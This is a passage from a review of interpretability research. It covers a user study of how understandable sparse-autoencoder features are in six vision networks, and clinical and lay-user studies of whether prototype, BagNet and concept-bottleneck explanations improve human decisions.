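Participants in the new study cannot answer by eliminating wrong options. A TopK autoencoder extracts features from each network, and the researchers chose the three most important to the network's prediction on each of 559 photographs. Participants saw an artificial image and nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, along with heat maps of where it responds in the photographs. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the description task, they wrote what the feature stood for and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After quality checks, the analysis included about 13,400 responses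 from 377 people.

The pointing score corrects for how widely a feature responds. Let $p$ be the percentile of the clicked pixel in the new photograph's heat map, as a number from 0 to 1, and let $p_\mu$ be the percentile of the map's average value. For a click above the average, the score is

$$s=0.5+0.5\,\frac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu}$$

and for a click below it, the score falls from 0.5 to 0 in the same way. If the average lies at the 60th percentile, a click at the 90th scores $0.5+0.5\times0.3/0.4=0.875$ and one at the 30th scores 0.25.

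The table shows the pointing scores multiplied by 100. The description score is the similarity CLIP computes between a description and the parts of the photographs that activate the feature. Descriptions of unrelated features score 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Network | Pointing | Description | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
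| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models, which are about the same size. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 came last in pointing and agreement. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do, which is a reason to be careful with studies that only collect ratings.

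The ranking depends partly on the method used to make the heat maps, which was RISE in the main analysis. When the researchers scored the same clicks with maps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed at the bottom, so the finding that their features are hard to locate is better supported than the claim that foundation models are generally harder to understand.

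Networks whose features respond in small, confined regions had the highest scores. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between locality and score was 0.91 for pointing, 0.99 for descriptions and 0.82 for agreement. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better at pointing than DINOv2. Networks whose measures of broad similarity, for example between a buffalo and a spider, were closer to people's judgments also tended to have more understandable features. Six networks are too few to separate these two influences, and the RISE maps supplied both the measure of locality and the scores for the clicks. A response confined to a wheel is still plausibly easier to recognise than one spread over a whole street. But local features don't make the whole decision easy to follow, as people's trouble with BagNet's maps shows.

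### Comparing models instead of methods

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, want the whole field to make this change. They argue that researchers have spent more than a decade building and comparing explanation methods while hardly asking how interpretable the models are, or whether newer models are more interpretable. Existing tools can compare what different models represent and compute. It is harder to establish whether people can understand a model, and they insist that researchers measure this directly. They mean understanding by independent evaluators, on whom certification depends, rather than by experts who confirm what they already expect.

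This proposal is sensible because a hospital chooses a model, and no display can make a muddled feature clear. But people see a model only through some method of explanation, and changing the heat maps alone changed the ranking of several of the six transformers. A ranking of models should therefore hold for more than one method. It should also cover how a network combines its features into a decision, which the pointing and describing tasks do not test. Models with built-in explanations are easier to compare in this way, because the model and its explanation come together.

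### Doctors and built-in explanations

A study of whether explanations help people make decisions needs at least three conditions: people working alone, people who see the model's prediction, and people who see the prediction with its explanation. Without the second condition, researchers can't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the prediction.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics estimated the age of a foetus from ultrasound images of its head. The model was a version of ProtoPNet. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease with the help of a BagNet. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*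 (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), the participants were 705 people without special training. Some classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and others told two species of sparrow apart.

| Task and measure | Alone | With prediction | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of foetus, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Diabetic eye disease, accuracy | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
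| Emails, accuracy | 76% | 81% | 83% |
| Sparrows, accuracy | 73% | 79% | 82% |

In all four tasks, most of the improvement came from showing people the prediction. Adding the explanations improved results a little in each task, but never enough to rule out chance.

The effect of explanations varied widely from person to person around these averages. In the ultrasound study, explanations reduced the error of six clinicians by up to 7.1 days and increased that of the other four by up to 4.6 days. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as their age or experience, predicted who would benefit. One clinician complained that the marked regions "often bore no relationship to the test image". The clinician whose error rose most wrote that seeing how the model had reached its estimates was interesting.

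Nicolson and colleagues also measured how much the model influenced each estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{model's estimate}}$$

If a clinician first estimates 20 weeks, the model predicts 24 and the clinician settles on 23, the clinician has given the model's prediction a weight of $3/4$. The average weight was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations, not a significant change. The clinicians became slightly more confident but did not trust the model more, and after the study they were less comfortable with using such models in their work. Estimating age by eye was unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the small gain.

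The eye study gives the best evidence that explanations help. Djoumessi and colleagues trained their BagNet with a penalty on the total size of its evidence map, so that few patches carry evidence, and showed the doctors up to 12 boxes around the strongest patches. With the boxes, the average decision took 11.7 seconds instead of 15.9. On images with mild disease, accuracy rose from 48.3% for doctors working alone to 61.7% with predictions and 73.3% with boxes. Only the increase from 48.3% to 73.3% was statistically significant. Three of the six doctors had co-written the paper, and practice may have made the last task faster.

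BagNet probably did better here than with the birds because early diabetic eye disease shows up as tiny spots. These fit into a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, and an ophthalmologist recognises them at a glance. The boxes mark places worth checking, and the doctor can then judge the evidence independently of the network.

Explanations can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. *Proto-Caps* describes a model that rates lung nodules on visual attributes familiar to radiologists and shows a prototype for each attribute. Six radiologists made diagnoses with the model's predictions alone, with the attribute scores added, or with both the scores and prototypes added. The explanations raised the radiologists' accuracy when the model was right, but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when it was wrong. The radiologists said the explanations agreed with their own criteria. In the eye study,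 by contrast, wrong predictions had no detectable effect on accuracy, with or without boxes.

The form of the explanation may matter as much as the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews three studies of radiologists reading prostate scans. In one, ten radiologists rated attribution maps as untrustworthy and useless, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In a companion study, such maps did not help ten radiologists find lesions. In the third, seven radiologists who used interactive concepts reported better understanding and trust, and scored the scans more accurately. The studies were small and had different designs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

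### Correcting concepts in practice

In earlier tests of concept bottleneck models, a simulated expert supplied the corrections. Bogani and colleagues instead had real people correct models with only six concepts each. They avoided the problem of species-wide labels by choosing sparrow photographs in which all six features were clearly visible and checking the labels by hand.

Participants changed concepts more often when the model had got them wrong. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. With the emails, where concepts like "time pressure" are a matter of opinion, the figures were 22% and 9%. Participants were right about 88% of the sparrows when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. With the emails, corrections made no significant difference to accuracy.

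About a third of the participants who could make corrections never did. Among the rest, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% among participants who saw only predictions. But people who make corrections may be more careful, which could explain the difference. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the inactive participants made no difference for the emails. This is some evidence against that explanation, though care may matter less in a task that people already find familiar. Those who made corrections were also less inclined to agree that the model could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen its mistakes.

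There is less evidence from experts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave 12 people with expertise in dermatology a model that scored 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Each person judged ten skin images, seven of which the model had classified correctly. Seven of the 12 corrected the concept scores, making 93 corrections in total. About half of these clearly overruled the model. In the rest, the experts chose intermediate values or changed the same concept repeatedly, apparently to see what would happen. The study had no group without concepts, so it can't show what effect the concepts had. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. Concepts made people agree with the model more often, but did not significantly improve their decisions.

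### Whether a false explanation can be useful

Judging explanations by their usefulness may favor persuasive ones, even if they are false. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 70% of the time and a model is right 90% of the time. A false explanation that persuades the doctor always to follow the model raises the doctor's accuracy by 20 points. A false explanation could also have improved results in the ultrasound study. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so clinicians who copied it would have done better than they did with the real explanations.

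The danger is greatest when designers aim for explanations that users will agree with. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), which first reported the experiment with the six radiologists, calls it crucial that explanations match the user's intuition. A convincing but false explanation would meet that requirement. *GRAPE* (2026), which presents a prototype model for chest X-rays, warns that a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model decides and could anchor a doctor's judgement to a misleading picture.

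One safeguard is to report results separately for cases where the model was wrong, as the lung and eye studies did. An explanation that only persuades people will do harm in those cases. A helpful one should let people reject more of the wrong predictions without rejecting the right ones. There was some sign of this in the email study. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction.

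Asking people to predict the model's output is a stricter test of an explanation, because a map that highlights a husky's face won't help anyone predict a classifier that relies on snow. But a false explanation can still pass if the features it highlights and the features the classifier uses always appear together in the test photographs.

So showing that an explanation is useful can't replace tests on the model itself. *Deep Prototype Learning* recommends evaluating medical prototypes at five levels, including whether removing a prototype changes the prediction, whether experts find it medically meaningful, and whether clinicians decide better with the explanation than with the prediction alone. It found no study that covered all five. A prototype may help clinicians decide better even if removing it doesn't change the prediction, but it then gives them a false account of why the model made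 that prediction.
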